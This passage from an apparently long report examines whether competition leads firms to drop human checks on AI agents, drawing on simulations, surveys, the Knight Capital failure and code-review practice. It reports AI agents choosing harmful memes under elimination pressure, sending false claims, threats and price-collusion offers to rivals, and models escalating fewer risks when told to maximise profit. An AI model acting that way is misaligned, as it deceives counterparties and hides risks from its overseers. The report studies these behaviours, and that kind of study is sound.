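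Agents can also misjudge what competition rewards. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), agents picked internet memes to post for upvotes. When the agents could be eliminated for missing a target, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's rate of harmful choices rose from 39% to 61%. Yet six of the ten earned a lower return under this pressure than without it, and the more ethical agents finished higher in tournaments between agents.

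In that experiment, the threat of elimination pushed agents toward behaviour they didn't need in order to win. A manager who cancels claim reviews because she is afraid of her rivals could be making the same mistake. The agents kept choosing harmful memes at a high rate even after moderators punished them by removing one of their posts.

### A year of vending machines

The experiments so far are short, and most give each agent one narrow job. Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, gives agents a job closer to running a business. Typically, four agents each operate a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They start with $500, buy stock, set prices and can email one another. Each agent's score is its own profit. Their instructions contain nothing about honesty or collusion.

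Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 of these emails from 20 simulations with 13 leading models. They classed 12.6% as misaligned, meaning that they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude. Every simulation produced some misaligned emails. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims and about 21% involved collusion. In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to agree on a price of $2.50 for standard snacks. The classifications came mainly from an AI judge, but AI judges from two other companies produced similar overall rates of 10.4% and 11.5%.

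It isn't clear how much of this was dishonesty. Where a summary of the sender's reasoning was available, it confirmed a bad intention in only 33 of 218 misaligned emails. The agents also made 137 false claims about payments that they could have checked in their bank records. In 73% of those cases, the agent had read the records within the previous simulated day and still got it wrong. Many of the false claims may therefore be bookkeeping errors. A firm would need somebody to catch them whatever the cause.

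Li and colleagues looked for conditions that made such emails more likely:

- Scarcity. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock. That would raise a 10% chance to about 15%. The link was weaker, and no longer statistically significant, with labels from either of the other two judges.
- Bad company. The odds were 1.65 times as high if the sender had recently received a misaligned email from the same agent. This held up in every check, including comparisons of an agent with its own behaviour at other times.
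- Time. Misaligned emails became rarer as the year went on, the opposite of what the researchers expected.
- Falling revenue. There was no detectable link, but the data covered only 196 emails and leave a lot of room for one.

If receiving false emails causes agents to send them, a firm's honest agents could become dishonest by dealing with dishonest rivals. That would resemble a race to the bottom, but driven by imitation and retaliation rather than lost profits. However, the study was observational and did not establish that one causes the other. For example, two agents arguing over a missing delivery may both make false claims because their records are disorganized.

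More capable models, measured by how much money they made when they ran the business alone, were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails when they had competitors. Stronger models also did not single out weaker ones. The comparison covered 12 models, so it could have missed a modest link, but it gives firms little reason to expect a more capable model to be more or less honest with its competitors.

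Li and colleagues compared the solo runs with the competitive ones only on business results such as profit and days survived, not on misconduct. Twelve models earned $3,076 on average when they ran a machine alone and $1,447 when they had rivals. This shows that competition lowers profits, as it normally does, but not that it caused the false emails. A better test would count false claims in the agents' emails to suppliers in both kinds of run, since agents can send those emails with or without rivals.

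### The missing experiment

These simulated markets can all show which AI agent behaviour is profitable, but not whether a firm that keeps human checks loses to one that drops them, because none of the simulated firms employs a person who could stop an agent.

The closest result on human checks comes from an experiment without competition. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), eight models reviewed documents for a fictional manufacturer. Each document contained an ambiguous warning sign, such as workplace accidents that doubled every quarter, along with an expert's reassurance. The models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of cases when they had no stated objective, and in 60.5% when their instructions included maximising the company's profits. The profit instructions also warned against both missing serious risks and escalating routine matters.

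This matters for firms that expect people to step in "by exception", as BCG puts it. These firms may still employ reviewers and have a policy of listening to them, but fewer problems reach the reviewers. A short paragraph of ordinary business language was enough to cause this. Companies without rivals also want profits, so the same thing could happen without competition.

Researchers could test the oversight claim by setting up 20 insurers with the same AI claims agent and the same starting capital. At some, a person would approve every payout. At others, a person would review a sample each evening, and the rest would have no human checks. Customers would choose an insurer based on price, speed and what they could find out about how it treats people. An insurer that ran out of money would close, and a copy of a profitable one, including its review policy, would replace it.

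The design would need several comparisons to be informative:

- Competition against none. Bastani and Cachon's work suggests that a firm may drop a check even without rivals. A market with a single insurer would show how many checks disappear for that reason alone.
- Who pays for errors. Checks might survive when insurers bear the losses and disappear when customers or strangers do.
- Agents that improve against agents that don't. If insurers dropped checks only after the errors had stopped, the oversight claim would gain little support.
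- Short runs against long ones. A short run could end before any rare, expensive error occurs, which would make dropping checks look safe.

Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment many times, because luck and timing affect who wins. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users chose among AI models according to whether the models had answered their questions correctly. Qwen3, the most accurate model, received 58% of the questions in the second half of the simulation if it had been there from the start, but only 36% if it had just entered. An insurer without reviewers could similarly win one run because it happened to attract customers early.

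Nobody appears to have run this experiment. A version with only AI agents would be cheap, since Pilgrim and colleagues needed only 15,000 answers to sums for their study. But its value would be limited, because the researchers would have to choose how much an error costs, how long customers will wait and how many errors reviewers catch. Those choices would largely determine which insurers won, just as the payment rules determined whether agents learned to do arithmetic.

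People would therefore need to play some of the roles. It is hard to predict whether a reviewer will still read the four-hundredth claim of the week, or whether a manager will keep paying her after months in which she corrects nothing. A large insurer could run part of this experiment on its own business by randomly assigning regions to different review policies and comparing losses, complaints and renewals over several years. This would measure how much human review costs and how much it saves, but it wouldn't show which companies survive.

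## Surveys and statistics on why firms adopt AI and what happens to those that do not

Managers have been deciding for several years whether their firms should buy AI, and researchers have begun to compare the firms that did with those that didn't.

### What chief executives expect

Gartner (2026), a company that advises executives on technology, surveyed 469 chief executives and other senior leaders worldwide. Of the chief executives, 54% said they had automated only specific tasks, and 13% expected this to still be the case at the end of 2028. Another 32% expected to use AI that learns and adapts to help people make decisions, and 27% expected their organisations to "operate primarily without human intervention".

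If those forecasts come true, the delegation claim will hold for a large minority of firms. But "primarily" could describe a company where agents do the routine work and people approve large decisions. In another release, Gartner (2026) wrote that autonomous business "does not mean humanless business". Only 17% of the chief executives expected AI to change their customer base significantly. That is hard to reconcile with a widespread fear of losing customers to faster rivals, although some may have thought the question was about the kind of customers they serve.

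The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 chief executives, conducted between February and April 2026, at organisations with a median revenue of $5.8 billion. On average, the executives estimated that AI makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention and expected this to reach 48% by 2030. IBM's examples of such decisions include updating prices, allocating stock and rerouting shipments. Ordinary software did some of this long before companies sold AI agents, so part of the 25% may be older automation relabelled as AI.

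Smaller European companies, by contrast, described only 2% of decisions as fully automated in a European Commission survey from October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*. The two surveys asked different questions of different firms, but the gap between 25% and 2% suggests that nobody has a reliable figure for how much firms delegate.

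Chief executives have also overestimated how soon AI would drive growth. In 2024, nearly half of those IBM surveyed expected advanced AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026. In 2026, 10% said it was. The two figures are not fully comparable, because IBM asked about generative AI in the first survey and AI agents in the second. Executives have since become more optimistic, and 72% now expect AI to be mainly driving growth by 2030.

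### Fear of falling behind

The best survey evidence that competitive pressure affects investment comes from an earlier study by IBM (2025), also of 2,000 chief executives. Of those surveyed, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. IBM's *2025 CEO study* (2025) found that 66% of chief executives in Britain and Ireland felt they had to take more risks than their rivals.

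These executives are responding to competition they expect. They also reported that only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. The investment may still be reasonable. If four projects cost $1 million each and three return nothing, the fourth has to return more than $4 million for the spending to pay off. But an executive who invests before understanding the value can't know whether it will.

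IBM asked about "some technologies", which needn't mean AI, and it sells both AI and advice on using it. Its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote in the same study that leaders who don't use AI are making "a conscious business decision not to compete". The executives surveyed were more cautious, and only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology.

In the European survey, half of smaller firms named high costs as a barrier to adopting AI, and 49% named legal uncertainty. A firm that expected to close without AI would probably find the money or accept the legal risk, so these answers suggest that many managers don't yet think their firms need AI to survive.

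### How many firms use AI

AI use is far lower in official statistics than executives' talk suggests. The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, asking whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In the European Union, about 20% of enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

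*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains two breaks in the American series. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which left out uses like marketing and bookkeeping. In October 2026, after an executive order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The result was 24.6% just before the second change and 24.2% just after, so the new wording seems to have made little difference.

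Willison's update shows that AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, use was between 21% and 24%. A chart widely shared in September 2025, based on the old question, had seemed to show large companies giving up on AI.

Ordinary businesses have also predicted their own use of AI quite well over short periods. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. Actual use was about 21% six months after the start of that period and about 25% six months after its end. They may be better forecasters than the chief executives because six months is a short time and starting to use AI is largely their own decision.

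Nearly all of the increase in the share of firms using AI must come from existing firms that adopted it and new firms that started with it. The survey reaches only businesses that are still open, so closures among firms without AI would also raise the share, even if nobody new adopted it. But if 17 out of 100 firms use AI, 32 of the other 83 would have to close for closures alone to bring the share to 25%. People would have noticed closures on that scale.

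### Why estimates run from 20% to 86%

Other surveys find much higher use. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* describes a survey in which researchers at three central banks and an Australian university put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), the payments company Ramp instead counts which of its business customers pay an AI company. This count misses free tools and AI built into other software. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had completed the bank's training programme for small businesses.

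| Source | Who is counted | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, in Cyprus Mail | EU enterprises with 10 or more employees | 2025 | 20% |
| US Census Bureau, in Kent Applied | US businesses with employees | November 2026 | 25% |
| Ramp, in St. Louis Fed | Ramp's US customers | September 2026 | Over 50% |
| Executive survey, in NBER | Firms in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% (US: 78%) |
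| Goldman Sachs, in The Tribune | Graduates of its programme | August 2026 | 86% |

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025, which found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of workers were employed at firms that used AI. These figures can all be right. For example, a town might have nine firms of five people each and one firm of 155. If only the large firm uses AI, and half of its staff use it themselves, then 10% of firms use AI, 39% of workers use it, and 78% work at a firm that uses it.

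Allen thinks differences of this kind are the main reason the surveys disagree, but they can't be the whole explanation. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census figure by number of employees, which raised it only from 18% to 32%. The rest of the gap to 78% must come from something else, such as what respondents count as use. A manager who once asked a chatbot to draft a letter may report using AI in one survey but not in another.

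Allen also suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report using AI. If so, the "adopt AI or die" message inflates some of the figures that sellers then cite as proof that everyone else is adopting AI.

High adoption can also mean shallow use. Although 86% of Goldman Sachs' graduates used AI, only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. The last figure is the most relevant to the delegation claim because it shows that most American firms using AI at the start of 2026 still used it as a tool.

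### Does competition make firms adopt AI sooner?

How useful AI is for a firm's work seems to affect adoption more than how many rivals the firm has. In Ramp's data, the information industry leads in adoption, finance and insurance come next, and hotels and restaurants come last of the seven industries listed. Restaurants face intense competition and often close, so they would probably be among the first to adopt AI if competition were the main reason for adopting it.

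This comparison is crude, because restaurants and software companies differ in many ways. A better study would compare similar firms in the same industry, some of which suddenly faced more competition. Economists have done this for earlier technology. *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) studied European firms as imports from China grew, and used the removal of import quotas on Chinese textiles to isolate the effect of competition. Firms that faced more Chinese competition filed more patents, used more computers and became more productive. Jobs also shifted towards firms that were already more advanced.

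The two effects, adaptation within firms and the growth of some firms at the expense of others, were about equally large and together explained about 14% of the technological upgrading in Europe between 2000 and 2007. That supports a mild version of the adoption claim, in which competition speeds up adoption but most adoption happens for other reasons. Cheap imports are also a different threat from a rival with better software, because a European textile maker couldn't buy what made Chinese labour cheap.

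### Do adopters do better?

Firms that use AI tend to perform better, but they often did so before adopting it. In the executive survey, larger, more productive, higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report on the study.

When strong firms adopt AI more often than weak ones, AI can look valuable even if it does nothing. Suppose 50 strong firms grow 10% a year and 50 weak ones grow 2%, with or without AI. If 40 of the strong firms and 10 of the weak ones adopt it, adopters grow 8.4% on average and the others 3.6%.

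In a survey of small American businesses reported in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, revenue grew in 2025 at 68% of businesses that used AI frequently, 43% of those that used it occasionally and 37% of those that rarely or never did. Revenue fell at 21% of the rare users and non-users, compared with 8.7% of frequent users and 9.6% of occasional ones. The warning in "adopt AI or die" is about decline, and frequent users were only slightly less likely than occasional ones to see revenue fall. Growing businesses may use more AI because they have more work to do, and PYMNTS cautions that the figures don't show that AI causes growth.

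In the same survey, 23% of the businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the job, and 14% were earning money by fixing what AI had produced.

IBM's most striking result, that "AI-first" organisations had 17% higher revenue growth over the previous three years, is even harder to interpret. IBM identified these organisations based on whether their leaders agreed with five statements, including one about having a team to assess quantum computing. Having such a team seems more like a sign of a rich company than of one that uses AI well. The growth also came before the survey, so it may have paid for the AI. IBM says readers shouldn't treat its findings as causal.

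Bonney and colleagues have better data, from a nationally representative survey. They found a robust correlation between a firm's commercial performance and how broadly it used AI, but this too could be because successful firms adopt more AI.

Following firms or countries over time removes some of the problem. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) uses fixed effects, a method that compares each unit with itself over time, so lasting differences between strong and weak units don't affect the result. It finds that AI adoption and labour productivity in Europe rose together between 2021 and 2025, especially for image recognition and process automation. Other changes over those years, such as increased investment in new equipment, could still have raised both.

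*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measured investment in AI at American companies from 2010 to 2018 by counting employees with AI skills. To separate the effect of AI from the strength of the company, the study relied on the fact that some firms already recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research. Firms that invested more in AI grew faster. A typical difference in investment went with about 20% more sales over the eight years. The growth came mainly from new products and was concentrated among larger firms. The researchers found no clear gain in productivity, which counts against BCG's story of a rival that wins by cutting costs. But their data end before ChatGPT, and agents that settle claims may affect costs more than the AI of 2018 did.

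Executives reported that AI had very little effect up to the end of 2025. In the four-country survey, 89% saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and the average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%. They expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years. Since 60% expected no gain, the others must have expected about 3.5% on average. AI has improved a great deal since the survey, so these forecasts may be too low.

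Cutting staff doesn't seem to raise the returns companies get from AI. Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenues of at least $1 billion that were testing or using AI agents or similar automation. About 80% of these companies had reduced their workforce, but those with high returns had done so at nearly the same rate as those with poor returns. In the Census survey, only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. The Gartner figure covers large companies that had invested heavily in automation, and is weak evidence about the typical firm.

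None of these studies shows that firms without AI are more likely to close than similar firms with it. Researchers would have to link AI use to business closures over several years to show that, and most firms that use AI today started using it too recently for that.

### How quickly markets remove weak firms

Research on other differences between firms gives some idea of how quickly competition drives out weaker ones. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant more productive than 90% of plants makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one more productive than only 10%. This gap conflicts with Friedman's argument about selection, which implies that inefficient firms should soon disappear and the remaining ones should be about equally productive.

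Executives expect far smaller gains from AI. A firm that gives up a 1.4% improvement will barely move in its industry's ranking, although the loss could hurt a business with very thin margins.

Individual plants move up and down within that range. The estimates Syverson reviews imply that a plant 20% less productive than its industry's average will typically be 12% to 16% below the average a year later. A late adopter may therefore have time to catch up.

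Unproductive plants close more often, but Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson's *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008) found that demand mattered more for survival than efficiency did. The study covered American plants that made simple products such as bread, concrete and plywood. It used data on both prices and quantities to separate how efficiently a plant produced from how much customers wanted its product. An inefficient bakery can stay open for years if its customers like the bread or live nearby. An insurer that pays people to review claims could survive in the same way if its customers value the service enough to pay for it.

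The pace also varies between markets. Concrete is too heavy and sets too quickly to travel far, so each area has its own market. In *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004), Syverson found that areas with denser construction had fewer very inefficient plants, because builders there could more easily switch to another supplier. "Adopt AI or die" should therefore be a more serious threat to a car insurer on a price comparison site than to the only accountant in a small town.

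Bloom and Van Reenen's *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007) scored 732 manufacturers in the US, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, such as setting targets and dealing with poor performance. Firms with better scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. But many badly managed firms were still in business, especially where competition was weak or the founder's eldest son had inherited control.

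### Could AI speed this up?

Good management, like AI software, is cheap to copy. In an experiment reported in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave randomly selected Indian textile plants free advice on basic practices like keeping the factory floor tidy and recording why machines broke down. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Because the plants were selected at random, the gain can't be explained by stronger firms choosing to improve, which studies of AI adopters can't rule out. None of these practices was secret or expensive, but most plants hadn't adopted them, and competitors hadn't driven those plants out of business.

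An insurer can buy an AI agent to handle claims much more easily than it can change its managers' habits. To get value from the agent, it may still need cleaner records, changes to jobs and someone who knows which claims the agent gets wrong. A new company has no habits to change, and Allen notes that younger firms are active users of AI. If AI does cause weak firms to leave the market faster, the pressure may come first from newcomers, although a new insurer still needs a licence and enough capital to pay claims.

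Slow firms could also stay in business if they can easily copy faster rivals, which gets easier as the software sold to everyone improves. Suppose two insurers are the same size, and one starts using an AI agent that lets it grow 30% a year while the other doesn't grow. After five years, the slower insurer has 21% of their combined business. If it instead buys the same agent after two years and then grows at the same rate as its rival, its share stays at 37%.

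AI may do more to speed up selection by changing how people buy. If customers' agents compare every insurer at each renewal, insurers can no longer rely on customers staying out of habit, and the insurance market becomes more like the market for concrete in a busy city, where buyers can easily switch suppliers. Inefficient insurers would lose business sooner, and so would careful ones if the agents can compare premiums but not how fairly each company handles claims.

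## What has happened to human checks in real companies and markets

Stock markets stopped requiring human approval of individual trades long before anyone sold an AI claims agent, so they provide the longest record of what competing firms do with their checks once machines act faster than people. Software companies and doctors are at earlier stages of the same change. A check can change because rivals dropped theirs, which clearly supports the oversight claim. It can also change because it costs too much, people have come to trust the machine, or a regulator stepped in, and these reasons do not clearly support the claim.

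### Trading faster than anyone can approve

By 2010, a trading program could send more than 1,000 orders a second, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Nobody could approve orders at that rate. A broker could use software to reject orders that were far too large or absurdly priced, but this added a small delay that some customers wanted to avoid. Under an arrangement called naked access, their orders went straight to the exchange in the broker's name with no filter. The SEC cited an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of daily trading volume in US shares.

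Some brokers refused to let customers trade without pre-trade risk checks because of the danger. The SEC warned that without a rule, these brokers could be "compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to allow it. This closely resembles the claim that competition will erode human oversight of AI, although the safeguard here was software, not a person. The warning was also a forecast by an agency justifying its own rule. The brokers who refused were still in business, and the SEC believed that most brokers already had some controls of this kind.

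The rule banned naked access. Every broker must now filter orders before they reach an exchange and keep control of the filter. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls each year. The SEC accepted that this would slow trading and raise costs, but the rule slows every broker at once. Nearly all the firms and investors who commented supported the aim, as one would expect of competitors in a race to the bottom, but they were less happy about the cost. The SEC estimated that setting up the controls would cost an average of $51,000 per broker, while one commenter expected to pay more than $2 million a year.

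### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC had calculated that a faulty program could send $720 million of unwanted orders in two minutes. On 1 August 2012, with the rule already in force, something similar happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs the failure:

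1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that told the function to stop once it had filled an order, and didn't test the function again.
2. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg. Nobody checked the installation.
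3. On 1 August, 212 customer orders set off the old function on the eighth server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.
4. Staff who were trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then began to do the same thing.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight had people who could see the problem but no working way for them to stop it, so it barely had a human check. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position build up on a monitoring screen. The screen raised no alarm, didn't show the limits the firm was breaking, and wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. Knight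 also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Trading was too fast for anyone to approve each trade, but a second technician could have checked the eighth server before the market opened without delaying any trades. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the disaster. Competition may have made Knight hurry to prepare for a new trading programme, which regulators approved on 3 July and which began on 1 August. But the SEC blamed missing procedures, and Knight had been careless before. In October 2011, a mistake with test data cost it nearly $7.5 million, and it fixed only that particular problem.

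Knight is therefore evidence that a firm can neglect a cheap and valuable check even when it bears most of the loss itself. It is a poor example of rivalry forcing a firm to drop a check. Knight suffered far more in the market than from the legal penalty. Its parent company combined with a competitor, Getco, the following year. The penalty was $12 million, less than 3% of the trading loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

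Knight broke the rule even though its staff had reviewed the firm's controls and believed that they complied. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's own regulator, still describes firms that let an exchange set their limits or can't document their annual review.

### Code that people no longer read line by line

Programmers now face a problem similar to the traders'. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), describing Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, while engineers increasingly direct and review its work. The filing doesn't define a contribution or give the share of code that goes into use without human edits. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that such percentages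 are a weak measure of automation because nobody knows how to convert them into time saved.

The volume of code matters more for oversight. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If each engineer spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024, reviewing the larger volume at the same pace would take each of them over 45 hours a day.

Anthropic has therefore given much of the code review to Claude as well. Its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. The company's engineers had missed these bugs, so the reviewer adds to human checks, but it would still have missed most of them. A reviewer built on the same model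 that wrote the code may also share some of that model's blind spots.

People still take part in code review. Willison reports that the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reviews critical changes by hand and relies more on automated review for the outer parts of the product. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends a similar division to customers, in which AI examines every change and engineers judge whether it does what they intended and whether the risk is acceptable. AI review is spreading beyond Anthropic, and more than one in five code reviews on the code-hosting site GitHub involve an AI agent, according to GitHub figures in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*.

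### When approval becomes a habit

Claude Code used to ask users for permission before many of its actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most plans, so users no longer have to approve each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives as reasons that users were approving 97% of the requests, apparently often by reflex, and that business customers in auto mode ship about 25% more code changes.

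Both figures are less informative than they look. If 97% of the requested actions are safe, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of them. Planting dangerous requests among the real ones would show how many users were paying attention. The 25% may partly reflect which teams turned auto mode on early. Anthropic also benefits when agents run without interruption, because it sells the computing they use.

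Still, the check moved partly because people had stopped performing it well. Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, and he considers auto mode an improvement, but he notes that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. Interruptions replace some of the lost approvals. In an Anthropic study that The Decoder covered, experienced users let Claude run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps instead of 5%.

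Anthropic's employees can no longer approve every action its AI agents take. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that an automated screen examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocked actions. If the company's 5,300 employees had reviewed those decisions themselves, each would have had to review about 6,000 every day that month.

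Cost and speed explain most of this change. Rivalry probably adds to it, since slow review delays new products. Anthropic warns that human review will hold back AI development if people can't keep up with Claude's output, and O'Reilly reports that a product head there already describes review as the main constraint. But none of these accounts names a software company that lost customers because of careful code review.

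Human reviewers are also unusually easy to replace in software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that programs can test other programs and that errors tend to surface quickly. An insurer, by contrast, has no automatic test for whether it refused a claim unfairly, and may wait years for a court ruling.

### Reviewers who forget how to do the work

Reviewing an AI system's work can also make people worse at reviewing it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, messages and requests faster than its supervisor can follow them, so she starts to approve them without much thought. She also gets less practice at the work now that the agent does it, so her skill and grasp of the situation decline, and she is least prepared to step in when the agent fails.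 The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread through training. Developers often train AI models on people's feedback, and an agent trained on approvals that its users gave without reading may learn to treat its mistakes as acceptable.

The paper reviews other people's research and doesn't measure how quickly professional reviewers lose their skill, and some of its evidence comes from students or from programmers' descriptions of their own work. The evidence of inattention is firmer in aviation. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system was wrong, even though they had the information they needed in front of them.

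This problem is harder to solve than the human-AI contracting paradox, which is about the cost of getting a reviewer to pay attention. An adjuster can be paid a bonus to read a claim closely, but she would still lack the judgement that comes from settling thousands of claims herself.

Regular practice without AI can maintain reviewers' skill, but it costs money. Suppose an adjuster takes 5 minutes to review an AI agent's decision and 30 minutes to settle a claim unaided. If her employer has her settle one claim in 20 without AI, her average time per claim rises 25%, from 5 minutes to 6.25. A rival that skips the practice saves that money immediately, while its reviewers lose their skill over years. Competition could therefore weaken a human check without anyone deciding to remove it. Pilots have to fly regularly without autopilot, and a requirement like this doesn't put a careful airline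 at a disadvantage if its competitors face it too.

### A timetable for relaxing doctors' review

Utah is reducing physician review of one AI system's prescriptions in stages. A pilot that began there in October 2026 lets a system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

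A regulator approved these terms, so competition between companies didn't determine when the human check would move. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so its mistakes will mostly be mild and easy to correct, which makes its choices suitable for review afterwards.

These samples are small, though. Even if the first 100 prescriptions contained no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 without an error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. A service that treated 50 new patients a day would reach the 500th in ten days, before some side effects had time to appear. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would be reckless for a drug that harms one patient in 1,000.

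Competition could return through the states, because if companies moved to the states with the lightest terms, each state would have a reason to relax its own. One pilot can't show whether that will happen.

### A developer that won't stop alone

Companies that build AI offer a more direct test, because some say openly that rivals limit how careful they can be. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Such a commitment is much broader than a review of one decision, but it serves as an off-switch because it lets people halt the work if it becomes too dangerous.

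According to The State of AI, Anthropic said in June that it wanted the world to keep the option of pausing, provided that several leading laboratories in different countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. It wouldn't promise to stop alone, because it thought that would do little except change who was in the lead.

Anthropic's explanation describes a race to the bottom as a participant would see it, but it also suits a company that wanted to keep going for other reasons. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The company's actions are therefore better evidence than its stated reasons. Even so, Anthropic is the clearest case here of a firm naming competition as its reason for giving up a safeguard.

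Anthropic has kept one limit so far. In its amended filing, it told investors that it doesn't expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build successive models without meaningful human oversight, according to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). A company has to be careful about what it tells investors in such a document, so the statement is more credible than a blog post. Anthropic's commitment to this limit will be truly tested if a competitor removes its own people from that process and pulls ahead.

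### Asking for a common rule

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Slower progress could reduce the value of their employers' shares, which many of them presumably held.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a slowdown in September. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about AI "a hoax", while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. If Altman and Huang are right, competitive pressure is weaker than Anthropic thinks.

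Amodei proposed more detailed rules in November. Leading developers would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing, with independent evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block a dangerous training run, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation for its own benefit.

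The objection has some force. A large company can afford risk assessments and evaluators much more easily than a small one. Some commenters on the SEC's trading rule similarly complained that it would drive smaller trading firms out of the market. But a rule can protect large firms and also stop a race, and the parts of Amodei's plan differ in how much they favor large firms. The waiting period would most disadvantage whichever company had the strongest model, so it would be an odd request from a leader that only wanted to hold back smaller rivals.

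### Customers, courts and insurers push back

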